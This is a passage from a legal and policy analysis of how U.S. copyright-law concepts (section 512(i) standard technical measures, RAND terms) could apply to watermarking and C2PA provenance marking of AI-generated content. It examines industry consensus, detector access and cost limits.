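Under a presumption, the provider is $90,000 better off with a standard than without one, which gives it a reason to help write one. The AI Labeling Act's promise of deemed compliance has a similar effect. Either approach still needs a serious penalty for leaving output unmarked. If the provider expected to pay only $100,000 a year, it would not mark its output at all. The provider would also prefer the cheapest standard it could get, so a presumption still needs conditions on the standard's quality.

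### Immunity or copyright in return for watermarks

Two published proposals would reward watermarking, both through copyright law. Lin and Guan propose an "AI harbour" that keeps the basic exchange of the DMCA, in which companies receive immunity if they take steps against infringement. They would give each company duties that match its role:

- Suppliers of training data would disclose where the data came from.
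- Developers would select training data carefully, reduce the model's tendency to memorise works, and watermark its output.
- Deployers, the companies that offer the model to users, would filter output, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers.

According to the abstract, an "AI Division" in the U.S. Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards that industry had helped to develop. Endorsing a standard is easier than inventing one, but the Office has already doubted that it would get enough money and staff for even a smaller role in choosing technical measures.

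The division of duties is the most useful part of the proposal for marking because it makes the company that can build a watermark into the model responsible for adding it, which section 512(i) does not do. But a social network that only receives a picture from a user is not part of this supply chain, so the proposal would also need to require the network to keep the watermark readable after the picture is posted.

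The reward may also be worth less than when Lin and Guan wrote in 2025. An AI provider can infringe copyright directly, if the law treats it as the one making the copy, or indirectly, by helping a user to infringe. The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision has since made indirect liability much harder to prove, and a general-purpose image generator would usually neither induce infringement nor be tailored to it. If courts decide that the user makes the copy, AI providers will have little copyright liability for an AI harbour to remove.

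The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Tech Companies Agree to Develop Mechanisms for Identifying AI-Generated Works* (2024) suggests rewarding AI companies with copyright instead. It begins with a promise that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made at the White House in July 2023 to develop watermarks or similar tools. Because watermarks are a familiar sign of copyright ownership, the comment argues that a company that marks its output could also receive the copyright in that output by default. The value of those copyrights would give the company a reason to keep its watermarks working.

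A default ownership rule would also be easy for courts to apply. They would not have to examine every prompt and edit, as they might if ownership depended on the user's creative effort. Companies could still transfer the copyright to their users by contract.

The comment itself raises serious doubts about its proposal. A company might decide that the copyrights are not worth the risk of being held responsible for everything its users generate, and so prefer not to identify its output. The reward might also be too generous, since Congress could require marks without giving anything in return. Users who put real effort into their pictures would lose out unless the company gave them the rights.

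The proposal also assumes that AI-generated works can have copyright, which the comment calls a significant assumption. The *Thaler* ruling on human authorship has since weakened that assumption. An AI company usually has less to do with a particular picture than the user who typed the prompt, so Congress would have to change the law before there was any copyright to award. Even then, the most deceptive pictures might have no commercial value, because nobody is likely to pay to license a fake news photograph once a mark shows that it is AI-generated.

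If an AI company owned the copyright in the image of the flooded street, section 1202 might also protect a watermark identifying the company as the owner, subject to that section's strict knowledge requirements.

### A specimen clause

Nobody appears to have proposed applying section 512(i) itself to AI marks. The clause below combines the section's definition of standard technical measures, the duties in California's act and a presumption of compliance.

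> 1. An AI provider must mark the images, audio and video its system generates and offer a free way to check the mark.
> 2. A platform must keep any mark in a published format available to people who view the content.
> 3. If a company follows a standard marking measure, a court must presume it has met its duty under paragraph 1 or 2. The enforcing agency can rebut the presumption by proving the company knew its marks were failing.
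> 4. A "standard marking measure" is a technical measure for identifying AI-generated content that (a) AI providers, platforms and organisations that rely on marks have designated by broad consensus in an open, fair, voluntary, multi-industry process; (b) is available to any person on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms; and (c) does not impose substantial costs on AI providers or platforms, or substantial burdens on their systems.
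> 5. Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply whether or not a standard marking measure exists. The Federal Trade Commission may seek civil penalties for violations. This section does not limit liability for the content itself.

Paragraph 2 avoids the words "accommodate" and "interfere", which have caused much trouble in section 512(i). It applies regardless of why a mark disappeared, so a platform could not excuse itself by showing that it strips metadata from every file. It does not require the platform to run a detector on every upload.

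Section 512 already contains a similar duty that does not depend on a consensus. A caching service must not interfere with technology, such as a visitor counter, that sends information back to the original website. This duty applies only if the technology follows "generally accepted industry standard communications protocols" and does not significantly interfere with the service's performance.

Suppose the industries have designated C2PA's specification as a standard marking measure. OpenAI generates the picture of the flooded street with a signed manifest and offers a free checker, so a court would presume that it had met its duty. A competitor that used only a private watermark could still comply with the law, but it would have to show that its watermark and checker were good enough. If OpenAI learned that a software error had left a million pictures without manifests but did nothing, the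 agency could rebut the presumption.

The user then posts the picture on a social network, which recompresses it and so breaks the manifest. If the network signed a new manifest, or stored the original for viewers' software to find, a court would presume that the network had met its duty, provided the standard allowed that method. If the network dropped the manifest, it would violate paragraph 2.

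Without a standard, the network would have to keep marks available in whatever published format they used. This would give it a reason to join the talks and agree on a standard. But a small AI company could publish an unusual format and expect every platform to support it. Congress could limit the duty to widely used formats, as California does, though this could lead to disputes over which formats qualify.

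Now suppose the user adds a caption falsely blaming a named builder for the flood. The builder could sue the user for defamation, and section 230 would probably protect the network. The marks would not change either result, because the clause gives no immunity for content.

The clause also would not stop the user from removing the manifest before posting the picture, and it would not apply to someone who downloaded a model, deleted its watermarking code and used the model privately to make the same picture.

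## Does any marking scheme have broad multi-industry consensus?

C2PA's specification for signed provenance data comes closest to consensus, especially for images, and no watermark has comparable support. C2PA's members include most of the largest AI providers, several large platforms and nearly all the well-known camera makers. But Apple, Midjourney and some platforms have not joined, and the members have agreed on how to write a manifest but not that platforms must keep it.

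Limb (A) of the definition of a standard technical measure contains five tests, and the statute defines none of them. In ordinary language they mean roughly this:

- **Broad consensus:** most of the affected parties accept the measure, including the important ones.
- **Open:** anyone affected can take part in developing it.
- **Fair:** participants can influence the result, and their objections get a proper hearing.
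- **Voluntary:** nobody forces companies to take part or to agree.
- **Multi-industry:** the participants come from more than one kind of business.

For AI marks, the affected parties would be those in the specimen clause: AI providers, platforms and organisations that rely on marks.

### What consensus means to a standards body

Standards bodies rarely require everyone to agree, and C2PA's rules are typical. C2PA operates legally under the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit. The foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) defines consensus as "general agreement and the absence of sustained opposition", which need not be unanimous. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, similarly looks for substantial agreement among the parties directly affected and expects a body to consider objections and try to resolve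 them.

Suppose 18 of the 20 companies in a group support a rule for storing manifests in video files. If the two objectors are small camera makers, the group must listen to them and perhaps change the text, but it can then go ahead. If the objectors are the two largest video platforms and they refuse to give way, the chair would find it much harder to call the same 18-to-2 split a consensus, because the rule depends on video platforms.

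The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requires formal votes as well as consensus. In the procedure ISO (2026) describes, a technical committee first reaches consensus on a committee draft. National standards bodies then vote on a "draft international standard", which needs approval from at least 75% of those voting, and vote again on the final text.

Under these definitions, consensus is measured only among participants, so a company that never joined a group cannot oppose anything inside it. Because limb (A) requires a "broad" consensus, a court would probably also ask who did not take part.

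### Who decides in C2PA

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo authentication company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. It now has three classes of member. The fees below come from C2PA's introduction for prospective members (2025), and the numbers from its *Membership* page.

| | Steering | General | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to join | By invitation | By application | Open to all |
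| Membership fee | $27,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Number of members | 11 | 37 | Several hundred |
| Working groups | Any | Any | Those the Steering Committee chooses |
| Vote in a working group if consensus fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on the final specification | Yes | No | No |

Steering and General members must also join the Linux Foundation, which costs extra, though non-profits can pay a lower C2PA fee.

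A small video-hosting site that joins as a Contributor could object in the working group that a proposed rule is too expensive. The chair decides whether there is a consensus. If there is none, the group's Steering and General members vote, and the rule needs 75% of the active ones. The site can vote only if it pays to become a General member. At least 30 days after the group approves the text, the Steering Committee makes the final decision. The site has no part in that decision and can appeal only if someone broke the procedure.

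C2PA is reasonably open. Anyone with a "direct and material interest" may participate, the lowest membership class is free, and C2PA published its first draft specification for public comment in September 2021. But new members need the Steering Committee's approval, and members may not disclose unpublished discussions without permission.

C2PA's record on fairness is weaker. Its charter commits it to balance and to impartial consideration of objections, but at least six of the 11 Steering members offer generative AI, and only one, the BBC, is a news organisation. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, is a General member, so it can vote in working groups but not on the final text. An older version of the charter from the Joint Development Foundation let members appeal against the substance of decisions, but the 2025 version limits appeals to procedural errors.

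Only members who have taken part in a meeting, vote or decision in the past three months count towards the 75%, so a member cannot block a specification by staying away. This rule addresses a weakness in section 512(i), which copyright owners accused online services of exploiting in this way.

### Who takes part and who is missing

The membership page covers every group that an AI marking rule would affect, though unevenly. The table gives the best-known names.

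| Group | Steering members | Other members | Not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | ElevenLabs, Runway, Synthesia | Anthropic, Midjourney, xAI |
| Platforms | Google, Meta, TikTok | pixiv | Pinterest, Reddit, Snap |
| News and picture agencies, publishers | BBC | Agence France-Presse, Associated Press, *New York Times*, Shutterstock | Getty Images, Reuters |
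| Camera and phone makers | Google, Sony | Canon, Fujifilm, Leica, Nikon, Samsung | Apple |

Twitter joined the Steering Committee in 2021 but is no longer on it. The Contributors include an "X", which may be Twitter under its new name.

C2PA easily meets the multi-industry requirement. In *BWP Media v. Polyvore*, Judge Walker considered the six software and hardware companies behind the metadata guidelines too narrow a group. C2PA's Steering Committee alone includes a broadcaster, an advertising group, a camera maker and the owners of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube.

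A company can use the C2PA format without becoming a member. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, reports that Anthropic has indicated it will adopt C2PA. Midjourney adds no manifest and has given no date for starting. Katz, who works for Encypher, a provenance company and C2PA member, names Apple as the most consequential gap.

In September 2026, Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the phone signs the pixel data as the sensor captures it, and Apple's cloud develops the picture under an Apple signature. InfoQ describes this as moving trust away from C2PA. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature and recalls that WITNESS and its partners discussed trustworthy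 capture with Apple as early as 2016 or 2017. Still, the feature leaves one of the world's largest camera makers outside the consensus.

The U.S. Copyright Office proposed judging consensus on STMs by the industries directly affected, so how much Apple's absence matters depends on which industries those are. A rule for AI-generated content alone would not apply to ordinary photographs, so camera makers might have no say. Apple would still count to some extent, because it also offers software that generates images. If the rule covered the origin of all content, as California's act will from 2028, a consensus without Apple would be hard to call broad.

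C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" with live applications of Content Credentials. Its membership page lists only several hundred organisations, so most of the 6,000 must be affiliates, and the figure is not evidence that they helped develop the specification.

### C2PA at ISO

C2PA has tried to turn its specification into an ISO standard, but this has taken longer than planned. Slides from C2PA (2024) show that it had submitted version 2.1 for ISO's fast track by August of that year. The fast track skips the committee draft and begins with the vote on a draft international standard. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials* still described the specification as on its way to becoming ISO 22144.

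ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* records that this information science society voted "No" on the draft in March 2025. The society wanted the drafters to correct the list of other standards that the text relies on, including an outdated version of Dublin Core, a common set of metadata fields. It did not object to the design. ASIS&T is not a national standards body, so its vote could at most influence one. In standards bodies, objectors typically vote no and give reasons, and a small change may satisfy them.

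In September 2026, DIN, the German standards institute, still listed the document as "ISO/CD 22144" in *Authenticity of information*. CD stands for committee draft, an earlier stage than the one where the fast track began, so the text seems to have gone back to the committee. It does not appear to be an ISO standard yet.

Section 512(i) would not require ISO's approval, because Congress expected that ad hoc groups could develop measures too. Approval would matter more in California, where platforms must act only on specifications from an "established standards-setting body". C2PA calls itself a standards organisation in its slides, but its working group's charter includes the task of moving specifications to "a formal SDO [standards development organisation] such as the W3C or ISO". A platform that wanted to avoid its duties could quote that phrase to argue that C2PA is not an established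 standards-setting body.

### JPEG Trust

JPEG Trust, from the committee behind the JPEG image format, already has the ISO status that C2PA is seeking. Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC 21617-1:2025* (2025) describes the first part as a framework for establishing trust in media, including authenticity, provenance and integrity. ISO approved a second edition in January 2026, according to Unified Streaming's *MPEG 153 summarized by streaming standards emissary Mohamad Raad* (2026).

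The framework adds a way to judge provenance data. A newspaper could write a "trust profile" with its own requirements, such as a valid signature and no sign of AI generation. Software would compare a picture's data with the profile and produce a "trust report".

JPEG Trust has the strongest claim to an open and fair process because it went through ISO's consensus stage and national votes. Companies take part through their national bodies, so no company can buy a vote on the final text. But ISO's voters represent countries rather than industries, so a majority could approve a standard that most social networks do not intend to use. ISO approval is therefore not proof that platforms and AI providers support JPEG Trust.

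Raad, who attends standards meetings for the video company Unified Streaming, calls C2PA "the basis of JPEG Trust". The two are therefore not really rivals, and recognising JPEG Trust would largely mean recognising C2PA's technology through a more formal route.

### Watermarks that began inside one company

Google DeepMind built SynthID for Google's own products. That alone would disqualify it under limb (A) as it stands, which requires a measure to have been "developed" through a multi-industry process. If "designated" replaced "developed", as the Copyright Office has proposed, the test would be how many others have accepted SynthID, regardless of who built it.

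SynthID has made some progress toward consensus. OpenAI now adds it to images from ChatGPT, and Google's public detector covers content from four companies. A competitor's decision to use Google's watermark is better evidence of acceptance than membership in a committee. Still, four companies that mark content are not a consensus of AI providers, and their participation is not evidence that platforms or newsrooms accept SynthID. Anyone who adopts it also depends on a design that Google can change without a vote.

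Meta has published watermarking models that other developers can build into their systems, such as AudioSeal for speech and Video Seal for video. Publication makes the models easier to adopt and lets outsiders inspect the method. But the development process was not open in the sense of limb (A), because Meta's researchers chose the design themselves. Designation could remedy this defect too, but only if many competitors and platforms adopted the models.

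The word "developed" also causes a smaller problem for C2PA. C2PA released version 1.0 in January 2022, before Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon or TikTok had joined its Steering Committee. Its *News* page shows that the first four joined in 2024. A strict court might find that a narrow group developed the original design and the wider industry accepted it later. C2PA could reply that nearly all of these companies had joined by the time it released the current version, 2.3. If the word were "designated" instead, the court could ignore this history.

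A watermark designed jointly from the start would avoid the problem, but the joint work of 2026 is mostly preparatory. The committee responsible for JPEG Trust is also drafting a standard on media authenticity. Its first part, which only defines terms, was at the committee stage in February, according to *ISO/IEC CD 26080-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). The EU's Code of Practice gives AI providers until February 2027 to make detection of their watermarks interoperable but lets them keep different watermarks. Fábrega and colleagues call standards in this field "nascent" and observe that the methods' variety makes them harder to use together.

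C2PA does not resolve this disagreement. The C2PA explainer treats watermarks as a way to recover lost manifests, and different companies can use different watermarks to do this, so supporting C2PA does not mean supporting any particular watermark.

### Images, video, audio and text

A consensus about one type of content may not extend to another. If a marking rule followed the Copyright Office's approach, a court would look for consensus among the industries that handle each type. C2PA's case would be strongest for images, because the major makers of dedicated cameras have joined it, as have the companies behind most of the best-known image generators, though not Midjourney.

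Support for video is less advanced. C2PA added live video only in version 2.3, announced in February 2026. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia, Kodera (小寺, 2026) explains that broadcasters want an unbroken record from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. Sony released the first camcorder that supports C2PA in 2025. Adobe's Premiere can edit the footage without losing its record, but specialist news-editing software cannot yet, and broadcasters' servers and encoders also need new support. Even Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, limits its verification service for photographers to still images, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution*. These gaps mainly concern recorded footage, but AI-generated clips pass through much of the same equipment.

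Video standards groups have still moved towards C2PA. Unified Streaming's *MPEG 149 online but the vibe was fine* reports that participants in one meeting of MPEG, which develops video standards, were at first uneasy about focusing on C2PA, but by the end of the week more of them agreed that it had significant industry support. Unified Streaming is a C2PA member, so it may have been more likely to notice this shift.

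For audio, a claim of consensus would be more convincing for synthetic speech than for AI-generated songs. ElevenLabs, a leading maker of synthetic voices, is a General member. Although the US record companies' association is a Contributor, Spotify and the AI music companies Suno and Udio are not on the list.

The case for consensus is weakest for text. C2PA extended its manifests to plain text only in version 2.3, and under the EU's Code, free-form text is not expected to carry metadata. The *New York Times* and the scientific publisher Springer Nature are C2PA members, but people paste text into all kinds of email, messaging and office software, so a very large number of industries are affected.

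### Is the process voluntary if the law requires marks?

C2PA describes adoption of its specification as "opt-in". But since August 2026, AI providers in the EU and California have had to mark their output, and large platforms in California will soon have to read and keep some marks. A critic could argue that companies now join C2PA because they must. TikTok moved up to its Steering Committee in late July 2026, less than a week before the duties on AI providers began.

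The process is better seen as voluntary for now. Limb (A) applies the word "voluntary" to the standards process, and no law makes a company join C2PA or vote for its specifications. Neither EU nor California law names C2PA, and a company can meet its duty in another way, although that may be more work. Google and OpenAI joined the Steering Committee more than two years before the duties took effect, though they could see that laws were coming.

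The history of section 512(i) supports this reading. The committees used the DVD talks as their model of an ad hoc process, even though the film studios' bargaining power had left the manufacturers little choice but to negotiate. If Congress considered those talks voluntary enough, pressure to reach some agreement cannot disqualify a process.

China's GB 45438-2025 would fail the section 512(i) test because the government made it mandatory, regardless of what companies contributed to the draft. C2PA could face the same objection if a law required it by name, since companies' later support would no longer show that they had chosen it.

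### An agreement to write manifests, not to keep them

The most serious gap in C2PA's case is that joining does not commit a company to using its specification, which explains how to write, sign and read a manifest. The older charter stated that no member had to market any product based on C2PA's work, and the 2025 charter does not require members to use the specification either.

Walker likewise distinguished a standard for adding metadata from an agreement not to remove it. The distinction matters most for platforms, because a social network on the Steering Committee could help write the rules for manifests and still delete them from every upload. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data will limit such deletion from January 2027, but a legal duty is not evidence of consensus.

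C2PA could fill the gap itself by adopting a standard for platforms, such as one requiring them to sign a new manifest whenever they resize a picture. If the Steering Committee could not reach consensus and all 11 members were active, the standard would need nine votes, so any three members could defeat it. Google, Meta and TikTok together have three votes and would bear much of the cost.

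## Can marks and detectors be offered to everyone on fair terms?

C2PA's signed records come close to being available to everyone on fair terms, but today's text watermarks do not, because the AI providers decide who may check for them. Anyone can read a C2PA record, but a company needs a certificate from an approved issuer before other people's software will trust what it signs. Google and OpenAI have opened detectors for images and sound, though these suit someone checking one picture better than a platform checking millions of uploads.

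### What RAND terms are for

Limb (B) of the STM definition borrows its wording from patent licensing. Technical standards often include patented inventions, and a patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using it. Before a standards body picks a design, the patent's owner has to compete with the owners of other designs. Afterwards, everyone who follows the standard needs the patent, so the owner can charge for the lack of alternatives as well as for the invention. Standards bodies therefore commonly ask participants to promise in advance to license such patents on reasonable and nondiscriminatory (RAND) terms.

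Suppose a patented way of storing manifests saves a platform $10,000 a year compared with the best free method. Before there is a standard, the platform would pay at most that much for a licence. If a law then requires platforms to follow a standard that includes the patent, with a $1 million penalty for noncompliance, the patent owner could demand far more. A reasonable fee would stay near $10,000 a year. A nondiscriminatory licence would offer similar terms to similar companies, including the owner's competitors.

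The U.S. Copyright Office gives much the same reason for limb (B). Services must accommodate STMs to keep their safe harbor, so Congress wanted to stop an STM's owner from demanding unreasonable fees or refusing businesses it disliked. The Organization for Transformative Works, a fan fiction group, thought STMs should be free. The Office preferred the RAND approach, which allows a fee, because courts already know it.

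The Office treats limb (B) as a condition a tool must meet before it can become an STM, so an owner can keep a tool from becoming one by refusing to license it. The owner loses nothing under section 512(i) by refusing. Under the specimen clause for AI marks, a provider that kept its detector closed would lose the presumption of compliance and have to prove that its method was adequate. In the earlier example, that made a difference of $90,000 a year, so the provider would have at least some reason to share its detector.

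### Specification, patents, certificates and detectors

A patent licence and a published specification are usually enough to build a standard plug or video player. AI marking can also require a certificate that other people's software trusts, and a detector with the right key. Different organisations control these things:

| What a company may need | C2PA manifests | SynthID in images and audio | Text watermarks |
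|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | C2PA, which publishes it | Google | Google has published its method; OpenAI plans to release its own |
| Patents | C2PA members and any outside owners | Google and any outside owners | Each method's developer and any outside owners |
| Ability to write a mark that others trust | Certificate issuers on C2PA's trust list | Google, through its partnerships | Each AI provider, with its own key |
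| Detector and keys | Nobody, because reading needs no secret | Google and partners such as OpenAI | Each AI provider |

C2PA does best at letting people read marks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) notes that any C2PA-aware tool can read the credentials Claude models attach to files. Anthropic also offers a free checker, described in *Check if a file was made with Claude*, that runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves their device. A company can let people check files themselves because checking a signature takes only public information.

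Patents are a smaller but unresolved concern for C2PA. A standards group can set licensing terms for its members' patents, but those terms do not bind a company that never joined, such as Apple. Every standards group has this gap. Even with a RAND condition in a statute, an outside patent owner could still sue a company that follows the standard.

Writing a manifest that people will trust is harder. Suppose a two-person studio builds an image generator and signs its pictures with a certificate it made itself. A newspaper's software can confirm that nobody has changed a picture since it was signed, but it can't confirm that the signer is who it claims to be. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Content provenance*, reflects this distinction in the results its checker can report, which include "trusted" and the weaker "valid".

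To reach the higher status, the studio needs a certificate from an issuer on C2PA's trust list. C2PA also runs a conformance programme that tests whether products follow its rules. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) announced that the company had become a "Conforming Generator Product", which it said gives platforms a trusted way to read OpenAI's records and pass them along.

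Control of the trust list is therefore a kind of market power, much like owning an essential patent. If newspapers and social networks ignored manifests from unlisted signers, a studio that C2PA turned away could follow the specification fully and still gain little. The studio would compete with several companies on C2PA's Steering Committee. But C2PA cannot admit everyone, because a forger with a trusted certificate could sign a fake news photograph as the work of a real camera. Applying a RAND test would require checking whether C2PA publishes its criteria, applies them equally to members and outsiders, and charges a reasonable price.

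Some developers would fail even a fair test for admission to a trust list. If a model runs on the user's own computer, the signing key may have to be there too, and the user could copy it and sign anything. The EU's code of practice on marking recognises this problem and excuses providers from its key-security rule where secure handling is impossible. A trust list that made the same exception would lose its value. Excluding these developers would not be discriminatory in the RAND sense if the same security rule applied to everyone, but it would leave out many freely downloadable models.

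Access to a watermark depends more on its owner. OpenAI obtained SynthID for its images through a partnership with Google. A small developer of image generators cannot tell from that private agreement whether Google would offer it the same terms.

Publishing a text watermarking method lets others watermark their own text, but does not by itself let them detect anyone else's watermarks. Google DeepMind described its SynthID-Text method in *Nature* in 2024, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has open-sourced code for it. Anthropic built Claude's watermark on that method. But each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector cannot find another company's watermark even if both use the same method. Vappingo, an editing company, points out that Google's open code does not give people access to the private detector for text from Gemini.

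### Why an open detector is also a risk

RAND terms suit patents because a patent is already public, and one more licensee takes nothing from the others. A secret key, however, becomes less safe with each person who holds it, and a leak by any one of them harms everyone who relies on the mark.

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text by using a key and the preceding few words to choose between next words that would do equally well. The detector uses the same key to test whether a passage fits the choices Claude would have made, so anyone with the key could also make other text pass the test. C2PA signatures avoid this problem by using two keys. The signer keeps the private key, which creates signatures, and everyone else can have the public key, which can only check them.

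A forged AI mark can do as much harm as a missing one. Suppose a genuine photograph of a flooded street embarrasses officials who had promised better drains. If someone managed to add an AI provider's watermark to the photograph, a public detector would wrongly identify it as AI-generated. The more people trusted the detector, the more convincing the false result would be.

Attackers without the key can still use an open detector to test their changes to a file, as Young and colleagues warned. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to follow good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could weaken their marks, and encourages limits on the rate of queries.

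Keeping the detector closed has its own drawbacks. A rival AI company cannot recognise marked pictures that people bring to its editing tool. Researchers can measure the detector's mistakes only if its owner lets them, and a platform has to accept whatever limits the owner sets. If the owner goes out of business, its old marks may become unreadable. To address this last problem, the Code says that a signatory that abandons its own detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities. A replacement must still read the older marks.

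Copyright measures seldom raised this conflict so sharply. Content ID adds nothing to a video, so there is no mark to forge, and viewers have no need to run it. The people who wanted access were copyright owners, whom YouTube could vet one by one. Engine warned that describing a matching tool in public would help people evade it, but nobody expected the public to use one. AI marks are meant for viewers, any of whom might try to forge or evade them.

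Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that work more like digital signatures. The detector contains no secret, so anyone could run it without gaining the ability to forge the mark. This would remove the best reason for keeping the key private, but people could still edit the text and use the detector to check whether the mark was gone.

For watermarks with a secret key, the sensible compromise is to grant access under security conditions. This can satisfy RAND terms if the owner publishes the conditions and applies them to competitors as well as partners. "Any person" would then mean any person who meets the conditions, which is a looser requirement than the statute's wording suggests. A marking law should therefore specify which conditions are acceptable, because otherwise an owner could describe almost any refusal as a security measure.

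### Who can check what in late 2026

The text watermarks are new, and their owners are opening the detectors cautiously. The table shows what each company offers.

| Content | Who can check it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI images and audio | Anyone, on a website; developers, through an API | Finds only OpenAI's signals; strict rate limits |
| OpenAI text | Organisations that OpenAI approves | Case-by-case decisions |
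| Google images, video and audio | Anyone, on a website | No bulk queries |
| Google text | No public checker | Google keeps the key for Gemini |
| Claude files | Anyone with a C2PA tool | Works only while the credential is attached |
| Claude text | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | Private preview, by application |

OpenAI introduced its text watermark, textGrain, on October 5. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with "significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) says the watermark would reach eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its API can turn the watermark on worldwide, but only for some models. OpenAI kept the detector off the public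 web because it could miss watermarks or report them where there were none.

Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the kinds of organisation that may apply for the detector, including regulators, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and "EU civil society groups". A human rights group in Brazil may therefore receive watermarked text but not be clearly eligible to check it. The list also omits social networks and rival AI providers.

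Anthropic also admits "select enterprises" that must check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Wilson Sonsini notes that companies that build products on another company's model may need that company's help to comply. Suppose a startup sells a writing assistant that runs on Claude. The startup has a legal duty to make its text detectable, but Anthropic holds the key. If Anthropic admitted the startup's larger competitor first, the startup could have a good complaint under a RAND rule.

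Google has marked text from the Gemini app since 2024. The digital agency Opace reviewed Google's page on October 30 and found that the public checker accepts images, video and audio but not text.

Checking images and sound is much easier. A person can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's website for checking. Other companies' software can get the same kind of result through OpenAI's API, which takes one file at a time and accepts audio of up to 60 seconds. Organisations can apply for a higher rate limit, which OpenAI decides case by case.

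Meta was less open when the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared the companies in July 2025. Only Meta's own detector and its partner platforms could read the invisible marks on Meta's images, and Meta had not released the model behind them. Meta has published watermarking models for other developers, but these do not make those marks readable.

The public image detectors come close to satisfying limb (B) for an ordinary viewer, since they are free and open to all. They don't satisfy it for platforms, which need to make many queries and have no assurance that they can. So a web page that counts as "public" under Microsoft's definition may be useless to the companies that a marking law would regulate. The text detectors fail limb (B) for almost everyone, because even an organisation that qualifies has to wait for the owner's decision.

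### The EU's routes to shared detection

The EU's Code already contains access rules that resemble RAND terms. If the public may see a signatory's content, the signatory must normally let the public use its detector for free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a fair fee for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Around 190 companies and other organisations had signed the Code by August, according to Anthropic, and the European Commission says that it and the AI Board have found the Code adequate.

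Under the Code, regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups get free access to detectors with no limit on volume. Platforms are not on that list, and the Code only encourages signatories to work with others to build detection into the services where people share content. A signatory may also restrict a text detector to verified experts as long as such detectors remain unreliable.

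Free detectors would still leave a newsroom with a lot of work. The press standards body IPTC notes that someone checking a file currently has to try each watermarking system in turn. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way of making this easier. The Code describes three routes and also accepts another solution that works comparably well:

- **A standard API.** Every provider's detector accepts the same kind of request and returns an answer in the same form. A newsroom's software can then send one picture to several detectors without a special connection for each.
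- **A public signpost.** The provider adds a small, publicly readable signal to the content that says which detector to use. The software reads the signpost on a picture from ChatGPT and sends it only to OpenAI's detector.
- **A consortium detector.** Several providers build a shared detector that recognises all their marks. Any other signatory can join, including a small company, under safeguards for confidential technical information.

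A standard API would meet a RAND test only if each detector behind it did. Even if the request format were free for everyone, a company could refuse a rival's requests or answer only ten a day. The API would also do little to reduce the number of queries. With 20 detectors, a platform that receives a million pictures a day might have to send 20 million requests, which strict rate limits would make impossible.

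The signpost would easily pass the fair-terms test, because anyone could read it without permission. It would also spare the platform most of those requests, since each marked picture would go to one detector. But the platform would still need access to that detector. The Code requires only "reasonable steps" to make it available to the Commission and "relevant stakeholders", and it is unclear whether that includes a competing AI company. A public signpost also partly brings back the open-detector problem, because a false one could send people to the wrong place. The Code therefore requires safeguards against misuse and forbids solutions that weaken other watermarks in the same content.

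A consortium has the best chance of meeting a RAND test. It could publish one set of terms for all its members' marks, so a platform would not have to negotiate with each company. The members could also keep their keys inside the shared service and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. But the Code gives only signatories the right to join. The Commission lets AI providers, makers of AI models, and makers of marking and detection tools sign the relevant part of the Code, but a newspaper or social network that does none of these things has no right to join. The consortium would therefore have to let outsiders use its detector at the volume a platform needs, on published terms that apply equally to its members' competitors.

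No route would make today's text watermarks available to everyone, because the exception for verified experts applies whichever route a provider chooses. The Code treats that exception as temporary, but it lasts until more reliable text detectors become the state of the art, and the Code sets no date for that.

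## What would count as a substantial cost or burden?

Section 512(i) does not say how high a cost must be to count as substantial. The cost limit is also part of the definition of a standard technical measure (STM), which is a more serious weakness for AI marks. A measure that costs too much is not an STM for any company, even one that could easily afford it. Newer marking laws mostly keep the standard but excuse companies that would struggle to follow it.

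### What limb (C) covers

A measure fails limb (C) if service providers would face "substantial costs", or their systems or networks "substantial burdens". Costs are financial, such as licence fees and extra servers. Burdens affect how well a service runs, so a free tool could still fail if it slowed every upload or created a security hole. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised network performance and cybersecurity in its comments to the U.S. Copyright Office.

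Section 512(i)(2)(C) does not mention a measure's benefits. Suppose one measure would cost video sites $10 million a year and prevent $100 million in copyright losses, while another would cost $1 million and prevent almost nothing. Read literally, the provision could rule out the first measure and allow the second. A court might consider benefits when deciding whether a cost is substantial, but the text does not require it to.

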